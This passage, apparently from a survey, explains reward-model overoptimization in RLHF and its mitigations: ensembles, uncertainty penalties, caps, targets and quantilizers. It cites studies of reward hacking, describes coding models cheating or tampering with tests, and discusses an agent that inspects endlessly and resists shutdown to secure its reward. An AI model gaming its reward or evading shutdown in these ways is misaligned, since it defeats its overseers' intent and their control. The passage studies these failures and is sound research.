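| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
| B | 6, 5, 1, 0, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

B ranks above A under the mean but below A under the other two rules. B's scores differ from their mean by 3, 2, −2, −3 and 0, so the variance is 26/5 = 5.2 and the penalty is 2.6. Any λ above about 0.19 would put A ahead.

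The variance penalty quadruples when the spread of the scores doubles. The right λ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If every score is doubled, the mean only doubles, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. Subtracting the standard deviation avoids this problem. Taking the minimum score leaves no coefficient to tune, but a single model that wrongly gives a good output a low score is enough to give it a low reward.

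Taking the minimum can also fail because the models' scores may be offset from one another. Comparisons teach a reward model only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all its scores for that prompt would leave its predictions unchanged. If the models have different offsets, the minimum may just follow the model with the lowest one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

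### Errors that all the models share

Suppose output C is bad and all five models overrate it. All three rules rank it above both A and B, and the variance penalty lowers its score by only 0.01.

How well an ensemble works depends on how much of the reward models' error is shared. Each model's score is rᵢ = v + s + eᵢ, where v is the true reward, s is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is the model's own error. If the individual errors are independent, averaging k models divides their variance by k, but s stays in the mean m however many models there are. The shared error also cancels out of rᵢ − m, so it adds nothing to the measured disagreement. A policy can therefore escape the penalty by finding outputs with a large shared error and little disagreement.

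### Strong results with a gold model

Coste and colleagues used an open version of the gold-model setup. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the main experiments used five proxies of 44 million each. They trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at least that much.

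The first tests used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with it. Using the ensemble's minimum reward, or its mean reward minus a variance penalty, led to no overoptimization with or without label noise. Using the mean alone led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

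In reinforcement learning, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. When the researchers extended the runs with the small KL penalty from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable.

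The variance penalty also limited disagreement among the reward models. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean reward, but only about 20% with a variance penalty at λ = 0.1.

Much of the benefit in best-of-n came from averaging. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single reward models in 57.8% of comparisons, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance mattered more in reinforcement learning. With proxies of 7 million parameters, the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons, while the minimum won 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. That may be because reinforcement learning can move much further from the reference policy, where averaging a few models gives less protection.

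Ensembles of four or five models did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Choosing the best single reward model in advance would have been hard, because the loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which models would lead to overoptimization. The model with the highest loss did not, but some with lower losses did.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, because they found that reward models built on the same pretrained network share many errors. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five networks of each size differed only in random seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text they saw. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each network, giving 25 per task and size.

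These models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they differed on outputs optimized to score highly with one of them. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its score for the chosen summary was 2.21 points higher than its average for a random one. The gain was 1.96 points (89% of the original) when measured with reward models from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 points (76%) with models from other networks. The gap suggests that models with the same pretraining shared some of the first model's errors.

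Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In the same summarization test, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's output 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90.0% with separate pretraining. For the separately pretrained ensemble, the cautious rules did not improve on the mean. Subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%.

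The table shows results from reinforcement learning on assistant conversations with the smallest reward models. The scores come from the same kind of larger reward model. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference.

| KL coefficient β | Single model | Same pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
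| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Separate pretraining raised the best score and made the later decline much smaller, but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, the separately pretrained ensembles showed no such decline over the range of β tested.

The researchers also found real cases like output C. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the human comparisons. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made it easy to avoid contradicting the source. All the reward models in the ensemble encouraged these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

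Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when the choice between responses is close but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Evaluators can have the same problem. The larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, detected less reward hacking than a separate language model that was not trained on them.

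These results qualify those of Coste and colleagues but don't contradict them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model, and trained each policy roughly to convergence. Human comparisons may contain more misleading patterns that every reward model learns, although neither group tested this directly.

### Cheaper ensembles

Separate pretraining is far too expensive for most developers, and even separately trained reward models take up a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the pretrained network and learning a small correction to each weight matrix, in the form of a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. An ensemble can therefore share one large network and keep a small correction for each member.

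*UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to reduce compute. One is to put several scoring layers on a single network, although a study it cites found that LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking. Another is to average the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes little compute to run but leaves no disagreement between models to subtract.

LoRA ensembles may be even less diverse than ordinary ensembles, because their members share almost all their parameters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a training term that pushes the members' corrections in different directions. They trained only 1.25% as many parameters as their 7-billion-parameter network contains. Their ensemble's uncertainty rose steadily as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas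 an ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first and then did little to separate good outputs from overoptimized ones.

They tested the ensemble on summarization, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four random seeds. When training maximized the ensemble's mean, the gold score still rose and then fell significantly. Subtracting the standard deviation eliminated the decline. This is better evidence for the penalty than the results from Eisenstein and colleagues, whose cautious rules usually did no better than the mean.

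### Uncertainty from one reward model

Other methods estimate uncertainty without comparing models. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used a technique called the Laplace approximation. After training a reward model with LoRA, they measured how sharply the training loss rises when its LoRA parameters change. If the loss barely changes in some direction, the data have not determined the parameters well in that direction. The variance of an output's score is then approximately

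gᵀΣg

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters, and Σ is the inverse of the loss's curvature, including a small term that favours parameters near zero. With just one parameter and a curvature of 100, the parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1. If an output's score changes by 5 for each unit change in the parameter, the score has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Subtracting a reward model's estimated uncertainty from its score is meant to prevent overoptimization. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, one overoptimized policy produced a long string of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The response had a proxy score of 7.1 and a gold score of −0.9. In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 samples, subtracting the uncertainty gave considerably better gold scores than using an ordinary reward model. Ensembles also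 helped, and combining the two methods helped further.

The Laplace approximation could in principle flag output C, because each model's score for it might have a high variance even though all five scores agree. But the formula for combining the models assumes that their errors are independent. If each score for C had a variance of 9, the formula would give their mean a variance of 9/5 = 1.8, whereas the correct variance would be 9 if the models shared all their errors.

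Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed an even simpler estimate based on the last layer of a reward model. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers e, and the score is a weighted sum φᵀe. They summarize the training responses in a matrix M, which is the sum of eeᵀ over those responses plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and calculate

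U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b is a constant. Suppose e has only two components, 100 training responses have e = (1, 0), one has e = (0, 1), and the added matrix is the identity itself. M then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is about 0.10b for a new response of the common kind and 0.71b for one of the rare kind.

The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, so the evidence for this estimate is mainly experimental. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, U tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores more closely than did the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models. The difference was clearest on summarization, where increasing the ensemble to five models did not fix its failures.

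### One worst case for the whole policy

Penalizing each output separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose it's unclear from a reward model whether people prefer formal or casual answers, and the preferred style gains 1 point while the other loses 1. Separate penalties take 1 point from both styles, although only one can be the worse style. A policy that uses each style half the time would lose nothing on average, whichever style people prefer.

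Zhang and colleagues instead look for a single set of weights φ, within a plausible range, that makes the whole policy look worst compared with a set of reference responses. If g is the difference between the average e of the policy's responses and that of the reference responses, the worst case is

φ̂ᵀg − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where φ̂ is the trained set of weights. The second term pulls the policy toward the reference responses, especially along directions where the reward model has seen little data. Like the Mahalanobis penalty, it pulls equally hard at every distance in a given direction. Only the averages matter, which means that very long and very short responses could cancel out and go unpunished.

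In evaluations by GPT-4 and human annotators, this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 75% to 18% on summarization and by 31% to 20% on assistant conversations, with the rest ties. Much of the advantage on summaries came from good reference responses. When ordinary reinforcement learning used the same references, the margin narrowed to 55% to 39%. The full method also beat a version of itself without references by 74% to 17%.

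### Outputs that the data do not support

Instead of measuring uncertainty, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a simpler test of whether the responses used to train the reward model could have contained a given token in the same context. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in those responses. Tokens it gives a nonzero probability count as supported, and training assigns all others the lowest possible value. If the policy uses only supported tokens, the values of those tokens don't change. A neural network almost never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cutoff.

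The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported tokens became much more common as ordinary training overoptimized the proxy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of three sizes, the new method kept the gold score rising, while ensembles of four reward models still overoptimized. The method also worked at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could handle, which suggests that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

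The method lets a policy move freely among supported tokens and penalizes it as soon as it uses an unsupported one. It probably would not have stopped the assistant that answered half its questions with lists, because lists appeared in about 8% of the training responses and were therefore supported. Dai and colleagues say that their method assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar responses. They also warn that an unfamiliar prompt might have no supported response.

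### Minimizing regret instead of fearing the worst

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping a policy near its starting point limits how far it can exploit a bad proxy but leaves the proxy uncorrected, and can block real improvements too. They change the reward instead. Their method considers every set of rewards that differs from the proxy by a total of at most δ across the possible responses to a prompt. ("Wasserstein" refers to the way they measure distance between distributions of rewards.)

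A standard robust method maximizes the worst reward the policy could receive. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst regret, where regret is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy for the same rewards. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Probabilities of the three responses | Worst reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
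| 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Maximizing the worst reward splits the probability evenly between the first two responses, even though the proxy scores the first higher. Minimizing the worst regret gives the first response 75% and the second 25%, which helps if the proxy ranks responses correctly but gets the size of the differences wrong. But if the first response is a hack, this policy will still produce it most of the time.

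During training, the method adds a bonus for responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives. It lets δ grow in proportion to the KL divergence from the starting policy, so the correction gets stronger as the policy moves away from that starting point. The correction pushes the policy to spread its probability over more high-scoring responses rather than pulling it back to where it started.

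Wang and colleagues compared methods using a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, as an improvement over the starting policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret minimization | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 1.00 |
| Support-based penalty | 0.96 |
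| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-reward optimization | 0.79 |

Ensembles did poorly here, peaking below both ordinary training methods. But the peak doesn't measure how well a method prevents the later decline, which matters because a designer without the gold reward would not know when to stop. Every method could deteriorate once the policy moved far enough. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to estimate the initial δ and choose other settings for their own method, which would be harder with real human preferences. The experiment shows that the benefit of ensembles depends on the setup, but it tested only one small policy, which is not enough to rank these methods in general.

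### Model judges and automatic checks

Few studies appear to have tested ensembles on newer kinds of reward. Even the experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used relatively small reward models to score chat responses, so they provide little evidence about training in which a program checks the answers or a large language model grades them against a checklist.

An ensemble of automatic checks would behave differently because each check returns only 0 or 1. If a fraction p of the checks pass, the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With λ = 0.5, a program that passes four of five checks scores 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72, so the penalty barely lowers its score. Taking the minimum is much stricter, because the program earns a reward only if it passes every check. Neither rule helps against a program that tampers with the test software so that all five checks return 1.

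Language models from different developers might make more varied judges than reward models that differ only in their seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found a benefit from separate pretraining, which gives some reason to expect this. But if all the judges overrate long, confident answers, their agreement will still be misleading.

### The price of caution

Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each need about 70 gigabytes of memory at 2 bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for one. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can force developers to use smaller reward models, which are usually less robust to optimization. LoRA saves most of the memory, but every member still has to score each output. But Coste and colleagues argue that training several copies of an existing network takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, and they found that ensembles still helped with larger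 reward models.

Uncertainty penalties also discourage good outputs that are unfamiliar. Output B might be an unusually good answer that only the first two models score correctly. With the same disagreement and λ = 0.5, it would need a mean score above 4.6 to beat A. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too conservative about good outputs, even ones close to the training data. In their experiments, the penalty raised the gold score but lowered the proxy score, possibly because it discouraged the policy from exploring unfamiliar outputs of any quality.

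People could judge the outputs that the reward models disagree about, which would show which of those outputs are good and provide new comparisons that could improve the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their uncertainty estimates to choose data for this purpose. This method would help with outputs like B, but it would never select output C, because the models already agree about it.

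## Satisficing objectives: targets, caps and quantilizers

Under a KL penalty or an uncertainty penalty, training still increases the proxy reward whenever the gain outweighs the added penalty. A satisficing objective requires only a result that is good enough. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, whose satisficer stops searching at the first option above some threshold.

In machine learning, satisficing has led to caps, targets and quantilizers. A cap ignores any reward above a set level. A target penalizes a system for exceeding that level as well as for falling short of it. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the actions that a trusted policy might take, so its restraint comes from the trusted policy and doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

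### Caps and targets

If R is the total reward and T is the level that counts as enough, a cap replaces the reward with min(R, T) and a target replaces it with −|T − R|. With T = 100:

| Total reward R | With a cap | With a target |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | −40 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 140 | 100 | −40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −9,900 |

Above 100, the cap exerts no force, so a system on course to collect 10,000 gains nothing by stopping early. But the cap also removes the incentive that other restoring forces have to overcome. Suppose it applies to a policy's average reward. Once the average reaches T, even a tiny KL penalty meets no opposition, and the best policy is roughly the one closest to the reference among those that average T. (With heavy-tailed rewards, capping only the average is dangerous, for the reasons given earlier.)

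In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain why merely flattening the reward is not enough. An agent with several objectives can turn to another when the first starts to yield less, but an agent with a single objective keeps maximizing it as long as more reward has any value. The paper suggests the target formula above but does not test it. The formula penalizes each unit of overshoot by one unit, so its pull is the same at every distance from the target. Squaring the gap would make the pull grow in proportion to the distance, like a spring's.

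The designer also has to decide whether the target applies to each episode or to the average. An agent that collects a reward of 0 in half its episodes and 200 in the rest hits an average target of 100, but misses by 100 in every episode. With a target for each episode, the agent's best action depends on how much reward it has already collected. The standard equations of reinforcement learning assume that rewards add up, so Vamplew and colleagues recommend including past rewards in what the agent observes.

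Both designs limit the amount of proxy reward but not how the system gets it. A coding model with a target of passing 90% of its problems can reach it by cheating on 90% of them. A good level for T is the point where the proxy stops being informative, and finding that point takes some knowledge of the true reward.

### Bounded rewards for language models

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models, each covering a different aspect of quality. They found that past a certain level, more reward from a model went with worse evaluations, and that this level depended on how strongly the model was correlated with the others. They then used constrained reinforcement learning to keep each reward within its useful range.

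In these methods, each reward has a weight that rises while the reward is below its level and falls while it is above. If the weight changes by 0.01 times the gap after each batch, a reward that stays 2 units too high for 50 batches has its weight reduced by 1. Resistance therefore depends on both the size of the overshoot and how long it has lasted. The level acts as a target if the weight can become negative and push the reward back down, and as a cap if the weight stops at zero. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the levels within a single run, but it needs a separate measure of quality to guide the search.

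A softer cap is easier to apply. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) replaces the score r with 1/(1 + exp(r_ref − r)), where r_ref is the score of a reference response. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 6 to 7 points above adds only 0.0016. In the paper's tests, this kept training stable for two passes through the data and produced better chat models than other ways of reshaping the reward.

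The objection from Vamplew and colleagues applies here too, because the curve never completely flattens. With a KL penalty, the remaining slope hardly matters. But the original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every response in a group is near the ceiling, this scales the tiny differences up to the usual size and restores the incentive that the cap was meant to remove. A hard cap avoids this because all responses above it get exactly the same reward.

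Satisficing can also apply to only some of the objectives. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade et al., 2025) maximizes one reward while a model generates its answer, subject to thresholds on the others. For example, the method looks for the most helpful answer among those that are harmless enough. The thresholds protect the other objectives from being traded away, but nothing limits the helpfulness score, which could still be overoptimized.

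### Extreme ways to reach a modest goal

A satisficer accepts any plan above its threshold, including an extreme one, which it has no reason to prefer or avoid. If the most obvious way to earn 100 units happens to earn 10,000 and do a lot of damage, a cap at 100 doesn't discourage the agent from choosing it.

Uncertainty gives an agent with a capped reward a reason to keep optimizing. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 100 for delivering 100 parts, and there is a 1% chance that the whole delivery fails. Its expected reward is 99. If each inspection halves the chance of failure, successive inspections add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that isn't penalized for using resources would inspect forever. It might also prevent people from switching it off, since that would threaten the delivery. A target has the same problem, because missing it always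 lowers the reward. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each inspection would stop the agent after the sixth, but the designer would have to set a penalty for every resource that the agent could use.

Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, replies that agents should have many bounded goals. Homeostasis is the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. An agent that keeps strengthening the walls around its supplies neglects its other goals, so at some point it does better to stop. Pihlakas adds that any sub-agent the agent creates should take those goals into account too. The agent's own objective then penalizes excess. This works less well once all the goals are nearly satisfied, because the agent could still use spare resources to make their satisfaction slightly more certain.

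### A bounded reward that the agent could reset

A bounded reward can also fail when its best policy is harmless, because training may not find that policy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in small grid worlds, such as one where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew slowly and fell when the agent met it. The drive D was the sum of the squared needs, and the agent received the fall in D as a reward, in addition to the reward for finishing.

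Over an episode, those rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can't exceed 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An agent that finished quickly earned nearly 1 more. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and 71 of 80 without it. On another task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it.

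The agents were not maximizing their reward. After training, they earned about 0.7. On every layout checked, the best solution found used the reset once or twice, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46, after a small discount for later rewards. The trained agents chose almost at random, perhaps because the needs were so easy to relieve that the agents had too little to learn from. In one setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding a bounded reward that they could reset cut this to 1 of 20.

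Penalizing each reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer also saw agents without the reset action repeatedly drop and pick up the key, although this earned less than finishing the task. This happened in 27 of 60 runs when training rescaled the learning signal to a standard size in each batch, and in none of 60 when it didn't. The experiments used small worlds and a single learning algorithm, but they show that a limit on total reward does not by itself prevent exploitation.

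### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer form of satisficing. The designer starts with a trusted policy, perhaps a model of human behavior. A quantilizer ranks that policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability, and samples one of them in proportion to its original probability.

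| Action | Proxy reward | Trusted policy | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 5 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| D | 50 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

D might be an excellent idea or a trading strategy that crashes the market. The quantilizer makes it ten times as likely as before, while a maximizer always chooses it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple picked is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which one is rotten.

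The safety guarantee follows from one inequality. Write P(a) for the trusted policy's probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designer knows what it is. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

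E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q)·E_P[c].

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy causes an accident once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 actions, however bad the proxy reward is.

Q(a)/P(a) never exceeds 1/q, so the KL divergence from the trusted policy, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is at most log(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy only 0.00015 nats from its reference made some responses 10 million times more likely. A quantilizer would need a q of one in 10 million to allow that much amplification. It puts no penalty on raising an action's probability up to 1/q times the original and allows no increase beyond that, so it works more like a hard limit than a restoring force.

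Developers can build a quantilizer by sampling. For q = 0.01, a program draws 1,000 responses and returns a random one of the 10 with the highest proxy reward. A response with probability p appears 1,000p times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being returned, so the program returns that response with probability at most 100p, which is p/q. For best-of-n sampling, the corresponding limit is np.

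How a quantilizer breaks ties between equally rewarded responses can affect how often it cheats. In the earlier coding example, the reference policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. With q = 0.01, an arbitrary choice among tied responses could include all the cheats in the top 1%, and the quantilizer would then cheat 10% of the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that divides the probability among tied actions in the trusted policy's proportions, which would limit cheating to about 1%.

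### What the guarantee costs

The same 1/q limit applies to good actions. If the trusted policy finds a brilliant solution once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judges quantilizers and satisficers unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including safe plans.

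Choosing q means trading proxy reward against unseen cost. Suppose the trusted policy averages 10 units of proxy reward, its best tenth averages 20 and its best hundredth averages 24, while the cost that the proxy leaves out averages 0.5. The guaranteed true reward is the proxy reward minus 0.5/q:

| q | Proxy reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
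| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 50 | −26 |

Making q ten times smaller adds only 4 units of proxy reward but allows 45 more units of hidden cost. A designer would need an estimate of the trusted policy's hidden cost to choose q well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents, takes the threshold as given and leaves open whether an agent could adjust it while learning.

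Taylor proved that no other strategy does better against an unknown cost. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does, the entire cost might fall on that action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how much the guarantee depends on the proxy overrating actions. If the true reward can exceed the proxy by at most some amount, a weaker guarantee still holds. If it can exceed or fall short of the proxy without limit, only imitating the trusted policy has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard ordinary actions whose value the proxy had missed.

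### Stricter selection under heavy-tailed errors

The cost bound doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues studied this by choosing at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. They describe this as a possible model of a satisficing agent. A quantilizer does the same thing when q equals the trusted policy's chance of exceeding t. As before, the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an independent error.

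Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, usually just one of them is responsible, which is slightly stronger than the earlier definition of a heavy tail. Large values of the true reward V must also be much rarer than large values of the error X, so that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero for some p above 1. Under these conditions, as the threshold t rises, the average true reward of the selected outcomes falls back to its average without selection. A single huge error is enough to pass the threshold, so passing it gives almost no information about V.

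Theorem 6 gives the opposite result when P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero, as it does for normally distributed errors. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, the average true reward of the selected outcomes grows without limit. Each extra unit of error is so rare that outcomes with a high true reward have a large advantage.

A simpler case shows the difference at ordinary thresholds. Suppose half of the trusted policy's plans are good (V = 1) and half are worthless (V = 0). In the table, the heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, and the normal error has a standard deviation of 1.

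| Share of plans kept (q) | Good plans, heavy-tailed error | Good plans, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 18% | 69% | 83% |
| 1% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 50.5% | 98.6% |

When errors are heavy-tailed, most of the benefit comes from mild selection and stricter selection loses it, so the extra risk allowed by the factor of 1/q brings no gain. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice.

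### When the agent chooses many times

Taylor's bound applies to a single choice. Suppose an accident requires two unusual actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each independently once in 1,000 tries, so it causes an accident once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses separately at each step could take each action 10% of the time, so it could cause an accident once in 100 attempts, which is 10,000 times, or (1/q)², as often as the trusted policy.

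Over n steps, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ and the KL divergence can reach n·log(1/q). With a mild q of 0.1, six steps can make a one-in-a-million accident nearly certain. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, lists poor behaviour in repeated games as a known weakness of quantilizers.

The effects of repeated training can compound in the same way. If developers train a model to imitate the best tenth of its outputs, and after each round treat the result as the new trusted policy, three rounds can make a response 1,000 times as likely as it was originally.

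The smaller factor, 1/q, bounds the cost at each step, and therefore the total, if each step's cost depends only on the action taken there and earlier choices don't change the situation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to a wider class of multi-step problems and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the assumption about costs excludes accidents caused by a combination of several steps, as many serious accidents are.

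The agent could instead choose a whole plan at once. Taylor's bound then covers the entire plan, but leaves less room for improvement at each step. A factor of 100 spread evenly over 100 steps makes each action only about 5% more likely. A long task may therefore need either a very small q or a trusted policy that is already good at the task.

### Delegation and the source of trust

A satisficer might build a maximizer, because that can be an excellent way to meet a threshold. MIRI points out that building a maximizer is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted policy almost never hands its decisions to an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer rarely will either.

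That reply depends on which actions are common under the trusted policy. Programmers run optimization software all the time. If 1 in 200 of the trusted policy's actions launches a powerful optimizer without adequate limits, and those actions score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose them half the time. The bound still holds, but the launched optimizer is not a quantilizer, and the original quantilizer's objective gives it no reason to preserve its own restraint. Changes to the quantilizer's own code also stay rare only if they are rare enough under the trusted policy.

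*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. A record of human actions covers only situations people have already faced. A language model can imitate people in new situations, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes conditioning such a model on a high score as a natural way to build a quantilizer. But the guarantee is then relative to the model's accident rate, not that of real people. If the model, like the imitator in Cohen and colleagues' work, gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action people would never take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it 10% of the time.

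Training a quantilizer, rather than sampling from one, is also an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter. The comment contrasts quantilizers with risk-averse AI systems, which value each additional unit of reward less than the one before. A risk-averse system can still be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so existing training methods fit it more easily.

### Carey's tests

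One approach is to train on only the best demonstrations. Carey tested this on three tasks where the proxy reward differed from true performance:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get over a hill, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted points for doing so.

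For each task, Carey ranked recorded human attempts by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top fraction q. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy got high proxy rewards but poor true ones on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on each. Compared with imitating all the attempts, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

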